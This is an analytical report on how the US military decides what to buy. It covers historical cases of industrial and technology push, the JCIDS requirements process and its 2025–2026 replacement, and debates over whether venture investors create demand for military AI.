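The Sidewinder missile took nine years to develop, a pace Poole calls "leisurely," and contractors had time to explore several approaches to the key components. In the late 1960s, Richard Stubbing, a federal budget official, compared the electronics in 12 types of fighters, bombers and air-to-air missiles. He rated nine as high-risk, and six of those fell far below expectations. The Sidewinder was one of the successes. Later versions are still in service, which is good evidence that the need was real.

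China Lake's success is weak evidence that government laboratories generally make better proposals than companies do. John Foster, who succeeded Brown as the Pentagon's research director, thought that China Lake owed its achievements to McLean's leadership and that no other service laboratory had a comparable record. According to Hindsight's interim figures, the laboratories' share of events also fell from about 60 percent in the early 1940s to about 30 percent in the mid-1960s, as the rest of the country's scientific workforce grew much faster than theirs. A growing share of new ideas therefore came from organizations that might also hope to sell the result.

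### The follow-on thesis

James Kurth, a political scientist, made an influential argument for industrial push in the early 1970s. He noticed that when one of the large aerospace production lines was about to run out of work, the government usually gave it a new contract, often for a similar product. Lockheed's plant in Georgia went from the C-141 to the larger C-5A, for example, and Boeing went from one version of the Minuteman missile to the next. On this account, officials find something for the line to build because, if it closed, the Pentagon would lose a skilled workforce it might need later and legislators' districts would lose jobs. A company can therefore get a contract because it is running out of work, without convincing anyone that the next weapon is a good idea.

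In 1966, Autonetics, a division of North American Rockwell, won the contract for the Mark II, electronics to help F-111 aircraft navigate and find targets. Costs soon rose far beyond its bid. William George, who worked for the Pentagon's comptroller, reviewed the contract in 1968 and concluded that Autonetics had deliberately bid low and expected to recover its losses through later changes. According to Poole, George thought the company's incentives to control costs mattered little compared with its belief that good performance and timely delivery would assure it of follow-on contracts. But the Air Force saw no justification for the higher price and eventually cut the number of aircraft that would carry the full system from 315 to 96.

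The best objection to Kurth is that new orders would arrive as production lines emptied even without any push from industry. A line usually empties when the armed forces have enough of a weapon or the weapon is becoming obsolete, which is also when they would want a successor. The company that built the old weapon has the relevant engineers and tools, so it has a good chance of winning the next contract on merit. Kurth also studied a small number of production lines in a period when the Pentagon was signing many contracts, so some new orders would have coincided with an emptying line by chance.

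Separating these explanations requires cases in which companies ran short of work while the military had less reason to buy. The early 1970s come close. According to Fredrickson's *The Laird-Packard Way* (2020), the defense budget lost 16 percent of its purchasing power between fiscal years 1969 and 1971, and officials projected a loss of one million defense industry jobs. Another case followed the Cold War. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025) retells the familiar story that Pentagon officials told companies they could not all survive on a smaller budget and should merge, though its title calls parts of that story into question. If even the outline of the story is right, companies' need for work did not guarantee them new orders.

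Neither case refutes Kurth, whose claim was about the main production lines, not every job in the industry. In the 1970s, General Dynamics won a competition to build the F-16 fighter and built it in the Fort Worth plant that had made the F-111. The Air Force had a good reason to choose the F-16, which had beaten a rival prototype, but the order also came when Kurth would have predicted.

Another objection is that the United States faced real enemies. *The US Defense Industrial Base*, from CSBA, a Washington think tank that studies defense budgets, argues that the Cold War and North Korea's invasion of South Korea in 1950 made a large peacetime arms industry more or less unavoidable. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Cold War Resartus* disputes the idea that the industry grew solely in response to the Soviet threat. It cites a February 1943 speech by Lockheed's chairman, Robert Gross, when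 the Soviet Union was still an American ally. The speech is evidence of what the aircraft makers wanted, but their wishes were evidently not enough, because a large peacetime arms industry emerged only in the 1950s, after the war in Korea had begun.

Threats explain the size of the budget better than the choice of a particular weapon or plant. The Soviet Union gave the United States a reason to have missiles, but that doesn't necessarily explain why it ordered the next version when Boeing's workers needed work. Rivalry between the services, which counts as demand from leaders in this report, can explain some of these choices without any pressure from industry. If the Navy has a new missile, Air Force leaders may want one too, whether or not a factory is short of work.

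### Why missiles became more accurate

Long-range missiles became far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that this happened because particular institutions wanted greater accuracy and kept paying for it, and that it was not inevitable. Its supporters included guidance laboratories, such as the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Air Force officers who wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The Navy at first cared less about accuracy because it expected to aim its Polaris missiles mainly at cities, which are large targets.

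MacKenzie's best evidence comes from airliners, which used related guidance technology. Once their navigation systems were accurate enough to find an airport, airlines wanted cheaper, more reliable systems rather than more accurate ones, and accuracy more or less leveled off. The technology therefore developed differently for different customers.

Poole's history contains evidence on both sides. In the early 1960s, an Air Force study called Project Forecast recommended reducing the typical miss of a long-range missile from 1.0 nautical miles to 0.1. The Air Force proposed a new guidance system to achieve this, but in 1964 the office of the secretary of defense refused to fund most of it. This supports MacKenzie, because it shows that officials could block a project. Yet missile accuracy improved greatly by other means, which suggests that blocking one project did not remove the pressure behind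 it. Better accuracy also allowed for smaller warheads, which gave officials a reason to revise the US nuclear war plan between 1972 and 1974, so in that case the plan followed the technology.

The strongest case against MacKenzie rests on the military value of accuracy. Planners commonly measure a warhead's effectiveness against a hardened target, such as a concrete silo, as

Y^(2/3) / CEP²

where Y is the explosive yield and CEP, the "circular error probable," is the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads would land. Halving the CEP makes the result four times as large, and a designer would need a warhead eight times as powerful to get the same improvement from yield. Anyone who wants to destroy silos therefore has an excellent reason to want accuracy, whoever runs the laboratories. The Soviet Union, with very different institutions, also made its missiles more accurate.

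MacKenzie would reply that somebody first had to decide to aim at silos, and that the Navy's early indifference shows this was a choice. That seems right, but it is not evidence that sellers made the choice. Air Force leaders had their own motive, because accuracy let their missiles do something Polaris could not. MacKenzie's account therefore supports technology push from laboratories and demand from leaders much more than supplier push.

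### Origin and merit

Technology push also produced one of the Army's worst weapons. In the late 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission developed a nuclear warhead light enough for troops to use on the front line. Army ordnance officials looked for a way to fire it and settled on a recoilless rifle mounted on a jeep, which they called the Davy Crockett. The Army's chief of staff made it the top ordnance priority, partly to show that the Army could again bring a weapon into service within four years. Developers met their deadline in 1962, but the weapon was so dangerous and unreliable that by 1966 the Army had replaced it with a longer-range nuclear shell for an ordinary howitzer.

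Government technologists who saw a new possibility started both the Davy Crockett and the Sidewinder, with no vendor behind them. China Lake spent nine years developing the Sidewinder, while the Army rushed the Davy Crockett and combined its engineers' tests with the tests by troops, so users had less chance to reject it. The Army was also reorganizing its divisions for nuclear battlefields, so its leaders thought they needed the weapon.

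A real need doesn't guarantee a good product. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam, its pilots were aiming unguided bombs with methods that had barely improved since 1945. The Mark II avionics system was supposed to make their bombing more accurate. Air Force officers wanted reliable, low-maintenance equipment, but civilian research officials and scientific advisers pressed for something much more sophisticated, and the Air Force gave in. The estimated cost rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. By mid-1972, two years after a full wing of 72 aircraft should have been operational, the Air Force had only 24, and they were short of spare parts.

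David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense from 1969 to 1971, tried to make such failures less likely by having companies build and fly prototypes before the Pentagon promised to buy in quantity. According to Fredrickson, an Air Force officer who openly admires Packard, three of these competitions led to the A-10, F-16, F/A-18 and C-17 aircraft. The 1974 Army team shared this preference and called comparative tests "the only judge."

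These cases are few, and writers chose most of them because they went unusually well or badly, so they can't show how often push succeeds or whether it succeeds more often than pull. They do show that push is much older than venture-backed defense companies and has produced both excellent and useless weapons, so knowing who first proposed a weapon doesn't settle whether it is any good.

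## How a military need becomes a written requirement

Military equipment can work whether or not it began with a formal requirement, as the C-141 cargo plane did and the Sidewinder missile did not. But most equipment that the Pentagon buys in quantity eventually needs one, because a contracting officer can't order an outcome such as "fewer missed launchers." Requirements staffs write the document, often at a headquarters far from the unit that had the problem. They combine reports from several units, find out what companies can offer and consider what the budget will allow. This can improve the requirement, but it can also make it very different from what the unit reported.

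### One need, written three ways

The analysts in the Larkfield example kept missing rocket launchers in their drone video. Suppose their brigade keeps count for a month and reports the problem like this:

> In March, analysts watching video from eight drones missed 14 of the 31 rocket launchers that came into view. Each launcher parked for about six minutes.

The brigade wouldn't necessarily need software to solve this. A requirements staff that has settled on software might write a performance requirement, which states what the system must achieve and leaves the method to the companies:

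> The system shall alert an analyst to at least 90 percent of launchers within 60 seconds of their coming into view. It shall give no more than two false alerts an hour across all eight video feeds and shall work without a network connection.

The staff can justify the 60-second limit with arithmetic. A launcher stays in place for six minutes, the brigade's artillery takes four minutes to hit a target after getting the order, and an analyst needs one minute to confirm what the software found. That leaves one minute for the software. The limit on false alerts also needs careful wording, because if it applied to each feed separately, the analysts could get 16 false alerts an hour, or one about every four minutes, and would probably start to ignore them.

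The same staff could instead describe one company's product without naming the company:

> The system shall use a neural network trained on at least two million labeled drone images, alert an analyst within 30 seconds and show each launcher as a card on a shared timeline. The supplier shall have operated the system with an Army brigade for at least twelve months.

Suppose Larkfield's software takes 22 seconds, shows its results on a timeline and has been on loan to a brigade for the past year. A rival's software takes 45 seconds, finds more launchers and marks them on a map. The rival would meet the brigade's need but couldn't win the contract.

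Someone who suspects a disguised product description can check, for each condition, whether a system that didn't meet it could still solve the problem. A system that missed the timeline clearly could. The other conditions are harder to judge, because the staff could say that it wanted experienced suppliers and a margin for slow artillery crews. Checking where a number came from helps. The brigade's records explain the 60 seconds, but the 30 seconds may come only from Larkfield's brochure.

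### The joint system, 2003 to 2025

From 2003 to 2025, large programs usually had to go through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ran it. One of the system's main purposes was to keep the services from buying equipment that duplicated or couldn't work with another service's equipment.

An Army staff that wanted launcher-spotting software would have started with a gap analysis, comparing what units had to do in a war with what they could do. It also had to consider whether different training, tactics or organization would close the gap without new equipment. If not, the staff wrote an Initial Capabilities Document, in which it described the gap and made the case for buying something.

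The document then went to the Joint Staff, which could reject it for its formatting. Other services and offices commented on it, with the aim of reaching consensus. Major proposals went up to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), which is led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and includes the services' vice chiefs. The council "validated" the document, confirming that the gap was real and worth closing.

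Analysts next compared the costs and benefits of different ways to close the gap, in a study called an analysis of alternatives. The Army staff then wrote a Capability Development Document, with performance figures such as the 90 percent and the 60 seconds. For the most important figures, it set both a minimum and a more ambitious goal. This document also needed validation, normally before full development could begin.

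Users had a limited part in this process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 5123.01H Charters of JROC and JCIDS 2018* (2018) applied to both the services and the combatant commands, which direct forces from all the services in one region, such as the Indo-Pacific, or for one function. But a command generally needed a service to sponsor its requirement, and the service had its own priorities.

Approval was notoriously slow, and a single document once took 800 days, according to Greenwalt (2025) in *JCIDS is dead. Thank God. Here's what comes next*. An AI company may replace its model several times in that time, so the council could approve performance figures based on a product that was no longer sold. Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official now at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought that separating needs from money did even more harm. The council could declare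 a need valid, but the services kept spending their budgets much as before, and combatant commanders kept waiting.

### The memorandum of August 20, 2025

Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the end of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) on August 20, 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, this returned control of requirements to the services after 22 years. The details are in the Office of the Secretary of War's memorandum, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

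Hegseth and Feinberg told the council to stop validating the services' own requirements as far as the law allowed. The council had to stay because Congress had given it duties by statute. If a document still needs joint approval, the vice chairman must sign a memo giving the legal basis, and the Joint Staff has 15 days and one round of comments to decide. The services still write and approve requirements, so an Army staff can still ask whether the Army needs a product, but in most cases nobody outside the Army has to agree.

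The council's new job is to rank "key operational problems" once a year. Inside Government Contracts (2025), a law firm's blog, gives drone swarms, missile defense and contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) as possible examples. These problems come mainly from the National Defense Strategy and other high-level plans, so the list reflects demand from leaders more than from operators. The examples are also so broad that nearly any maker of sensors, jammers or interceptors could claim to have an answer to drone swarms.

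A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board links the problems to funding. Its chairs, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman, choose topics from the top of the council's list and can add their own. A leader who wants a particular kind of system can therefore get it considered even if the council ranked the underlying problem low or never discussed it. The chairs may start, change or end programs, and their decisions normally go straight into the budget request.

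The board also recommends how to spend the Joint Acceleration Reserve, which budget officials create by holding back part of the department's money before the services get their shares. The reserve began with the fiscal year 2027 budget cycle and should help with the valley of death. If Larkfield's software did well in a trial, for example, the board could find money for it without making Army headquarters cut something else. Under the memorandum, the reserve reaches the services through the annual budget request, so Congress still has to vote on it, although Greenwalt describes it as money for the current year.

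Companies will deal mostly with the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, a new organization under the Pentagon's research and acquisition chiefs. It gives industry a suitable version of each problem, discusses possible solutions and runs experiments with companies' products. It then recommends to the board what the reserve should pay for. Hegseth and Feinberg also ordered the services to review their own processes, talk to industry earlier and allow for buying a product before building one.

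### What had changed by late 2026

The Pentagon issued the memorandum again on November 7, 2025, together with one on arms exports and one on acquisition. The law firm Wiley summarizes all three in *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* (2025). The acquisition memorandum created "portfolio acquisition executives," who manage groups of related programs and can trade performance for speed or lower cost. It also directed buyers to put commercial products first, which strengthened an existing legal preference. If no commercial product will do, they must consider modifying one before they pay for new development.

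Hegseth also wanted competitive prototyping to replace the analysis of alternatives where possible. Prototypes provide better evidence than a paper study of whether a product works, but an analysis of alternatives can include options that no company sells. The brigade might do better with six more analysts, for example, but a prototype competition would not test that option. The new engineering organization may consider changes in tactics and training, which would help if its officials take that work seriously.

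New rules took effect on January 15, 2026. According to MHSRS's *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, a set of briefing slides from a military medical research symposium, the ranked list now consists of "joint operational problems." The services send in requirements they have already approved. The council can still review them for duplication and for whether systems work together, and it can call in an existing program that causes trouble. In what may be the reform's most important change for users, a combatant command can also write its own requirement, without a service sponsor, if leaving a gap open would be too dangerous.

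By the fall of 2026 the rules were in place, but practice had not caught up. In *Accelerating the Fielding of Capabilities for Combatant Commands* (2026), Tran and two colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, write that commanders still relied on other organizations' processes, which often produced equipment that suited one service, with little thought for the others. They propose putting a combatant commander in charge of a problem once it has money. McGrady, who runs CNA, a research organization that works for the military, similarly argued in *Why the last tactical mile is crucial to acquisition reform* (2026) that reform could succeed only if it reached the people fighting. The Marine Corps had only a proposed way of working when one of its officers prepared *Capability Development and the New Joint Force Requirements Process*, a trade-show session for Marine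 Military Expos.

These are opinions and plans. They don't show how long a requirement now takes or how many problems have received money, so it's too early to say whether the reform has made buying faster, let alone improved what the Pentagon buys.

### Faster routes

Some purchases avoid most of the normal process. If a combatant command has an urgent need in a current conflict, the January 2026 rules gave the Joint Staff 15 days to validate it, with the first equipment due within a year. For a conflict that the command expected, validation could take 45 days and the first equipment two years. Commanders had to show that people might die or the mission might fail without the equipment. In return for speed, the Pentagon accepted that training and maintenance might suffer. (Hegseth and Feinberg had ordered officials to simplify this process, so these limits describe only the rules as of January.)

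Urgent requests start with commanders, but a commercial solutions opening starts with a buying office, which publishes a short description of a problem and invites companies to suggest products. A company typically answers with a white paper of a few pages. The office asks the most promising companies to present their ideas, then negotiates with one or more of them. The process is narrower than the Air Force's "Open" competitions because officials name the problem, but they can see what is available before deciding what the system must do.

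These openings often lead to prototype agreements, which let the company and the users work out the details by trying the product. The Army's 1974 review called for something very similar. However, trials make it harder to tell an honest performance requirement from a disguised product description. If analysts have used Larkfield's software for eighteen months and like its timeline, they may sincerely list a timeline as something they need. The requirement for the production contract would then fit Larkfield perfectly, even though nobody meant to favor the company.

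For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI companies. These decision-makers found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, and they preferred agreements they could negotiate and revise to contracts with fixed requirements. Bowne was studying how to attract companies, which is reasonable for a military that depends on commercial AI, but a company's enthusiasm for a contract is not evidence that soldiers need the product.

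### Where a company can influence the result

A company can lawfully influence a requirement at almost every stage, and officials often want it to. Staff who have never seen current image recognition can't know whether a requirement to find 90 percent of launchers is easy or impossible to meet.

| Stage or channel | What a company can do | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of problems | Offer data and comments while officials prepare the list | Which problems seem urgent or solvable |
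| Market research | Answer requests for information and attend industry days | Which performance figures seem achievable |
| Demonstrations | Show or lend a product to units and requirements staffs | What users picture when they describe their need |
| White papers | Propose an approach in reply to an open call | Which technology officials consider |
| Experiments | Bring a working prototype when officials test solutions | What officials recommend for funding |
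| Former officials on staff | Explain who decides, when and on what grounds | How well the company's case fits official priorities |

Market research probably has the most effect on the wording of a requirement. Suppose the Army asks ten companies how fast their software can spot a launcher, and only one, Larkfield, replies with test results, which show a time of 22 seconds. The staff may then take 22 seconds as typical of modern software, and a limit of 30 seconds will look generous. Larkfield has told the truth and broken no rule. The staff could protect itself by working out the limit it needs, 60 seconds in this case, before asking any company.

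A demonstration influences the users themselves at an earlier stage, much like the free trial of the translation program. The requirements staff will receive the users' later requests as a need from the field, and may not know that a company visited first.

The new process gives companies more opportunities, and Inside Government Contracts advises them to seek chances to comment on the problem list, match their products to likely problems and plan their research so that it ends in an experiment officials can fund. Two of the blog's three authors are former senior officials. Stephanie Barna was general counsel of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Alan Estevez helped run Pentagon acquisition when the department spent $300 billion a year on contracts. Companies can pay for their inside knowledge of how legislators and buyers make decisions. Their advice is good evidence of what companies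 will try but weaker evidence of what works, since a law firm has an interest in making the process seem to require a lawyer.

Company executives can also advise the Pentagon through a program called BOND.

Some rules limit suppliers' influence. Under the memorandum, experiments with companies' products must follow procurement and ethics law. With some exceptions, federal contracting rules have long barred a company that writes the complete specification for a competition from supplying the product, and former officials may not lobby the government about a contract they worked on. These rules deal with conflicts of interest in particular purchases. They don't stop a company from persuading a staff, months before any contract exists, that modern armies need a certain kind of software.

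### Was the old check worth keeping?

Supporters of the reform prefer ranking problems to writing long requirements documents, which they argue fix the solution years too early. They also expect experiments to bring companies and users together. One supporter, Palantir's chief technology officer Shyam Sankar, celebrated the end of JCIDS in the Hudson Institute's *Dropping the Bomb on JCIDS* (2025). Palantir sells finished software, so it stands to gain when officials describe a problem and ask which companies already have a solution.

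But the case for the reform doesn't depend on Palantir. Greenwalt and Dan Patt, writing together, counted at least ten earlier attempts to fix the process, and Sankar lists five vice chairmen of the Joint Chiefs who tried. One of them, General James Cartwright, complained that people had "gamed" the process to death. The vice chairmen led the council, so they had more reason to defend the system than to attack it.

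Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, made the strongest objection to the old system in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform*. He said JCIDS added a lot of bureaucracy and very little value, and that its officials "never met a military service requirement they didn't like." If so, the Pentagon was waiting up to 800 days for approvals that were nearly always granted. Eric Felt, a former Air Force space official, added that the most successful recent programs had all been exempt from JCIDS. Felt's argument is less convincing, because leaders may have exempted programs that already had their support and a good chance of success.

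A senior service official, however, told Breaking Defense that the council had been an important gate "for rigor," because it let the rest of the military see what each service was building. For example, the official said, if the Army buys small drones for the Pacific, commanders there may find that the drones can't fly far enough to be useful. The official said the services can now buy faster, but asked whether they are "moving faster in the right direction."

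Kendall and this official could both be right. Kendall's remark concerns the proposals that reached the council, not any that a service dropped or improved because it knew it would have to explain the gap to outsiders. Nobody seems to have counted those, so it's hard to say how much the check was worth. The check could be worth more for AI than for familiar equipment. A service that asks for a new cargo plane knows roughly what it will get, but one that asks for targeting software may rely heavily on the seller's account of what the software can do.

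The effect on users is just as uncertain. Greenwalt, who supports the reform, worries that the new engineering organization could push combatant commanders aside because it belongs to the Pentagon's acquisition bureaucracy. The memorandum requires a detailed plan for engaging industry but has only one line on commanders' ordinary needs, directing the Joint Staff to keep receiving and ranking them. The January rules went further by letting commands write their own requirements. Companies' access, however, has certainly grown. Greenwalt welcomes the reform as industry's first "genuine opportunity" in decades to shape how the Pentagon thinks about its most important problems, which is what someone worried about supplier push would object to.

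In 2025 Congress considered other ways to speed up the process. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed ending the council's power to approve requirements and giving the new portfolio executives more freedom to manage them. The House committee would also have stopped the council from validating highly specific documents, but it wanted a new directorate to compare technologies and their costs before the deputy secretary decided whether to go ahead. Congressional officials hoped this would cut the process from 800 days to about five months. Under that plan, someone outside the service that wanted a product would still have checked whether a different or cheaper one would do.

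## The argument that companies and investors create the demand

Defense companies have always had reasons to influence what the military asks for. Several scholars argue that venture capital makes this incentive much stronger, because a venture fund can't succeed by owning slow-growing suppliers. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), by the political theorist Elke Schwarz, gives the fullest version of the argument and draws partly on the anthropologist Roberto González's 2024 report, *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*. Michael Brenes and William Hartung make a similar case in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024). In *A Violent Convergence*, Marshall (2026) complained that few academics study the economic interests behind war, though many would agree that think tanks and lobbyists guide much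 of US foreign policy.

As a set of premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Venture funds need a few of their companies to grow enormously within about ten years.
2. Existing military demand is too small or too slow for that.
3. Investors therefore work to change the market through lobbying, lawsuits, hiring and stories about future wars.
4. They succeed.
5. The military's use of AI therefore reflects investors' interests more than operational need.

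Schwarz doesn't quite claim that companies and investors create the military's demand for AI, and concedes that armed forces might benefit from more agility and some autonomous systems. But anyone who argues that suppliers drive demand has to go that far. If investors only helped startups take contracts from Lockheed Martin, they would have changed who supplies the military without changing what it wants.

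### How a venture fund makes money

A venture capital firm raises a fund from pension funds, insurers and other investors, buys shares in young companies and tries to sell them within ten to twelve years. The firm's managers keep 20 to 30 percent of the gains and charge an annual fee of 2 to 3 percent. Most funds aim to return three to five times the money they invest. Most of the companies fail or do only moderately well, so a few have to make up for the rest. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of returns.

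Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 50 companies and wants to triple its $500 million. The fund must then return $1.5 billion, and on that estimate three companies (6 percent of 50) would bring in $900 million of it, or $300 million each. That is thirty times what the fund paid for each stake. If the fund owns a tenth of each company when it sells, each of the three must be worth $3 billion.

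A startup that sells the Navy $40 million of sonar software a year would be a poor investment for this fund, even if the Navy were delighted with the software. If a larger company bought the startup for twice its annual revenue, the fund's 10% stake would be worth $8 million, less than the fund paid. The fund would have done better to back a product that every unit in every service could use.

Until recently, most defense startups could expect to sell for a low price. Schwarz quotes an account that puts the usual price of a software company at 10 or 15 times what is probably annual revenue (the account doesn't specify), and that of a defense company at only one or two times. The usual buyers were the prime contractors, whose own shares trade at low multiples and whose shareholders would punish them for paying more. Only about 1 percent of startups ever go public, so few could avoid selling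 to them at a low price. This is less of a problem now because firms such as Anduril have grown rich enough to buy other startups.

Fund managers can also profit before anyone sells a company. Each time a startup raises money at a higher price, the fund can mark up its stake, which helps the managers raise a larger fund and charge fees on it. Mark Howard, whose work on venture capital Schwarz uses heavily, concludes that investors can profit from the expectation of a crisis whether or not it happens. An investor could therefore profit from a predicted war with China even if the war never came and the Pentagon bought little.

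The pressure on AI companies may have another source. Phenomenal World (2026) links the pursuit of Pentagon contracts to AI's "profitability problem." If that is right, the cost of AI in general would create some of this pressure even without any fund's ten-year deadline.

### What a $61 billion valuation implies

Anduril, the maker of drones and battlefield software, raised $5 billion in May 2026 from investors who valued it at $61 billion, double its valuation less than a year earlier, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). A simple division gives the annual revenue that would justify this price:

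annual revenue = valuation ÷ revenue multiple

The right multiple is a matter of opinion, so the table gives four. The last column is for an investor who bought shares at a valuation of $61 billion and hopes to triple the money, which requires the valuation to reach $183 billion.

| Revenue multiple | Revenue that justifies $61 billion | Revenue that justifies $183 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (high for a defense acquisition) | $30.5 billion | $91.5 billion |
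| 5 | $12.2 billion | $36.6 billion |
| 10 (typical for software) | $6.1 billion | $18.3 billion |
| 15 (high for software) | $4.1 billion | $12.2 billion |

The Pentagon signs over $450 billion in contracts a year, and in 2024 the five largest primes received 30 percent of the total, or about $27 billion each on average. These figures come from FitzGerald (2026), in *A Tale of Two Markets*. If investors valued Anduril as they value a traditional defense company, it would need more revenue than the average top prime gets from the Pentagon. At a software company's multiple of 10, it would need $6.1 billion, which is still more than the 100 leading startups together won from the government in 2025. (Anduril also sells to allies and to the US border agency, so the Pentagon wouldn't have to supply all of this.)

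In March 2026 the Army gave Anduril a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. If the Army spent all of it, Anduril would get an average of $2 billion a year, about a third of the $6.1 billion. But the $20 billion is a ceiling, and the Army can spend less. It signed an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program back after the headsets had technical problems. By April 2025 it had committed about $1.4 billion, according to GAO.

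The prices investors have paid support the first two premises, because they make sense only if the military buys far more from startups than it has so far. But it doesn't follow that investors intend to create this demand themselves. An investor who expected a war over Taiwan, or who had seen how Ukraine uses drones, might pay the same price and wait for demand to grow.

### How much investors have put in

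Published totals for defense startup funding in 2025 differ by a factor of five, mainly because the firms that compile them define "defense startup" differently. *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports the two larger totals, and Tech Times reports the smallest.

| Compiler | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook | $27.2 billion | $49.1 billion | Venture deals, including "dual-use" companies that sell mainly to civilians |
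| CB Insights | $7.3 billion | $17.9 billion | Equity funding under its own classification, also with dual-use companies |
| Crunchbase | $2.8–3.8 billion | $9.6 billion | Military, national security and law enforcement startups |

PitchBook's total could include all the money raised by a company that sells satellite pictures mostly to farmers, if an army also found the pictures useful. Anduril's $2.5 billion round in June 2025 would make up about 5 percent of PitchBook's total but 26 percent of Crunchbase's. By the end of May 2026, Crunchbase had counted more than $14.6 billion for the year, about a third of it from Anduril's latest round.

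The choice of investment total affects the argument about cause. Schwarz relies on a broad count, in which investment in US defense startups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022. Much of that period came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the money seems to have arrived before the war. On Crunchbase's narrower count, funding rose from $1.6 billion in 2020 to $3.9 billion in 2021, stayed slightly below that level for three years and jumped only in 2025. That looks much more like investors responding to a war and growing budgets. The narrower count is probably the better guide, because hopes of civilian sales affect it less.

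Europe provides a rough check on whether investors follow military budgets. Some of the largest budget increases in 2025 were in Europe, yet by CB Insights' count equity funding rose only 38 percent there, to $2.48 billion, while it nearly tripled in the United States, to $14.2 billion. The number of deals, however, grew faster in Europe, by 67 percent compared with 30 percent in the United States. A few huge American rounds explain much of the difference in funding growth, so this evidence doesn't support either side.

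### Contact and influence

Most of the published evidence about lobbying and hiring shows only contact, such as a meeting between an investor and an official. Evidence of influence would also have to show that the official made a different decision as a result.

Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in defense startups, spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, and by about that time venture firms employed more than 50 former Pentagon officials. In June 2023, thirteen investors and companies, including Palantir and Anduril, wrote to the secretary of defense to recommend reforms, among them a fund to support proven products until regular contracts arrived. Schwarz also describes private dinners, trips and policy papers. These activities show that investors and companies tried to influence policy, but not that they changed anyone's mind. The $1 million is also small compared with the estimated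 $90 million a year that Uber spent on lobbying before it went public.

Lobbying records probably miss much of the contact between venture firms and the military. According to Brenes and Hartung, retired officers who join a venture firm don't legally count as lobbyists, even if the firm invests heavily in defense, so they can approach their old offices without the usual restrictions and don't have to report it.

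Some of what the thirteen signatories wanted happened. The Pentagon set up the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the military. According to GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), the unit had over $983 million in fiscal year 2024, more than five times as much as the year before, and the Pentagon had not requested about $589 million of it. The timing fits the idea that investors persuaded Congress. But the Pentagon had announced a larger role for the unit in April 2023, two months before the letter, so legislators may have been backing an existing plan. Draft legislation or testimony from the people who added the money could show whether investors persuaded them.

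Lawsuits are better evidence of influence, because a particular decision changed after a company sued. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 over launch contracts awarded without competition, and dropped the suit when the Air Force agreed to hold a competition. Palantir sued the Army in 2016 over an intelligence system, won in court and later got the contract. It told investors that the ruling had greatly expanded its potential market. However, the Air Force already wanted rockets and the Army already wanted intelligence software, so the lawsuits changed only who could sell them.

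The best evidence that investors' needs shaped the buying process comes from a book by Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped build DIU. Schwarz quotes it at length. They explain that the Pentagon usually took eighteen to twenty-four months to finalize a contract, and that no chief executive who needed revenue before the next funding round "can wait for the earth to circle the sun twice." So they created a faster process. This is much stronger evidence than contact alone, because the officials themselves describe how the timetable of venture capital affected a government procedure. Shah now runs a venture firm. Still, they were trying to get companies to sell to the military at all, and a faster contract doesn't determine what a unit asks for.

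Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, became chair of the Defense Innovation Board in 2016 and then led the National Security Commission on AI. In 2021 the commission urged the whole government to adopt AI widely and buy it faster. Schmidt also held investments in military startups, which was a clear conflict of interest, and an official commission has far more authority than a lobbyist. But the Pentagon had begun Project Maven four years before the commission reported, so at least some Pentagon leaders did not need persuading by then. Schmidt may have influenced them earlier, as chair of the board, but that claim would need evidence.

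The number of former officials on a payroll shows little more than that companies think their knowledge and connections are worth paying for. A researcher could get much better evidence by checking whether, after an official left for a startup, the official's old office bought more from that startup than similar offices did. Neither Schwarz nor the Quincy brief makes this comparison.

### Stories about future war

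According to Schwarz, investors and founders also create demand by describing a future in which their products are indispensable. They say that the Pentagon buys too slowly, that the prime contractors' ships and tanks are out of date, and that war with China may be close. Anduril's internal slogan, "China 27," means that it disregards any weapon that would not be ready for a war in 2027. Schwarz counts 604 mentions of China in the AI commission's report.

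Schwarz cites the Pentagon's adoption of Silicon Valley language as evidence of influence. The Army named an experimental unit the "10X Platoon," officials compared a new command network to Uber, and a Pentagon prototyping guide recommends failing fast and cheaply. This resemblance is weak evidence because it doesn't show who borrowed from whom or whether the borrowing changed any purchase. The Army's 1974 review had already recommended prototyping, before the investors became interested in defense.

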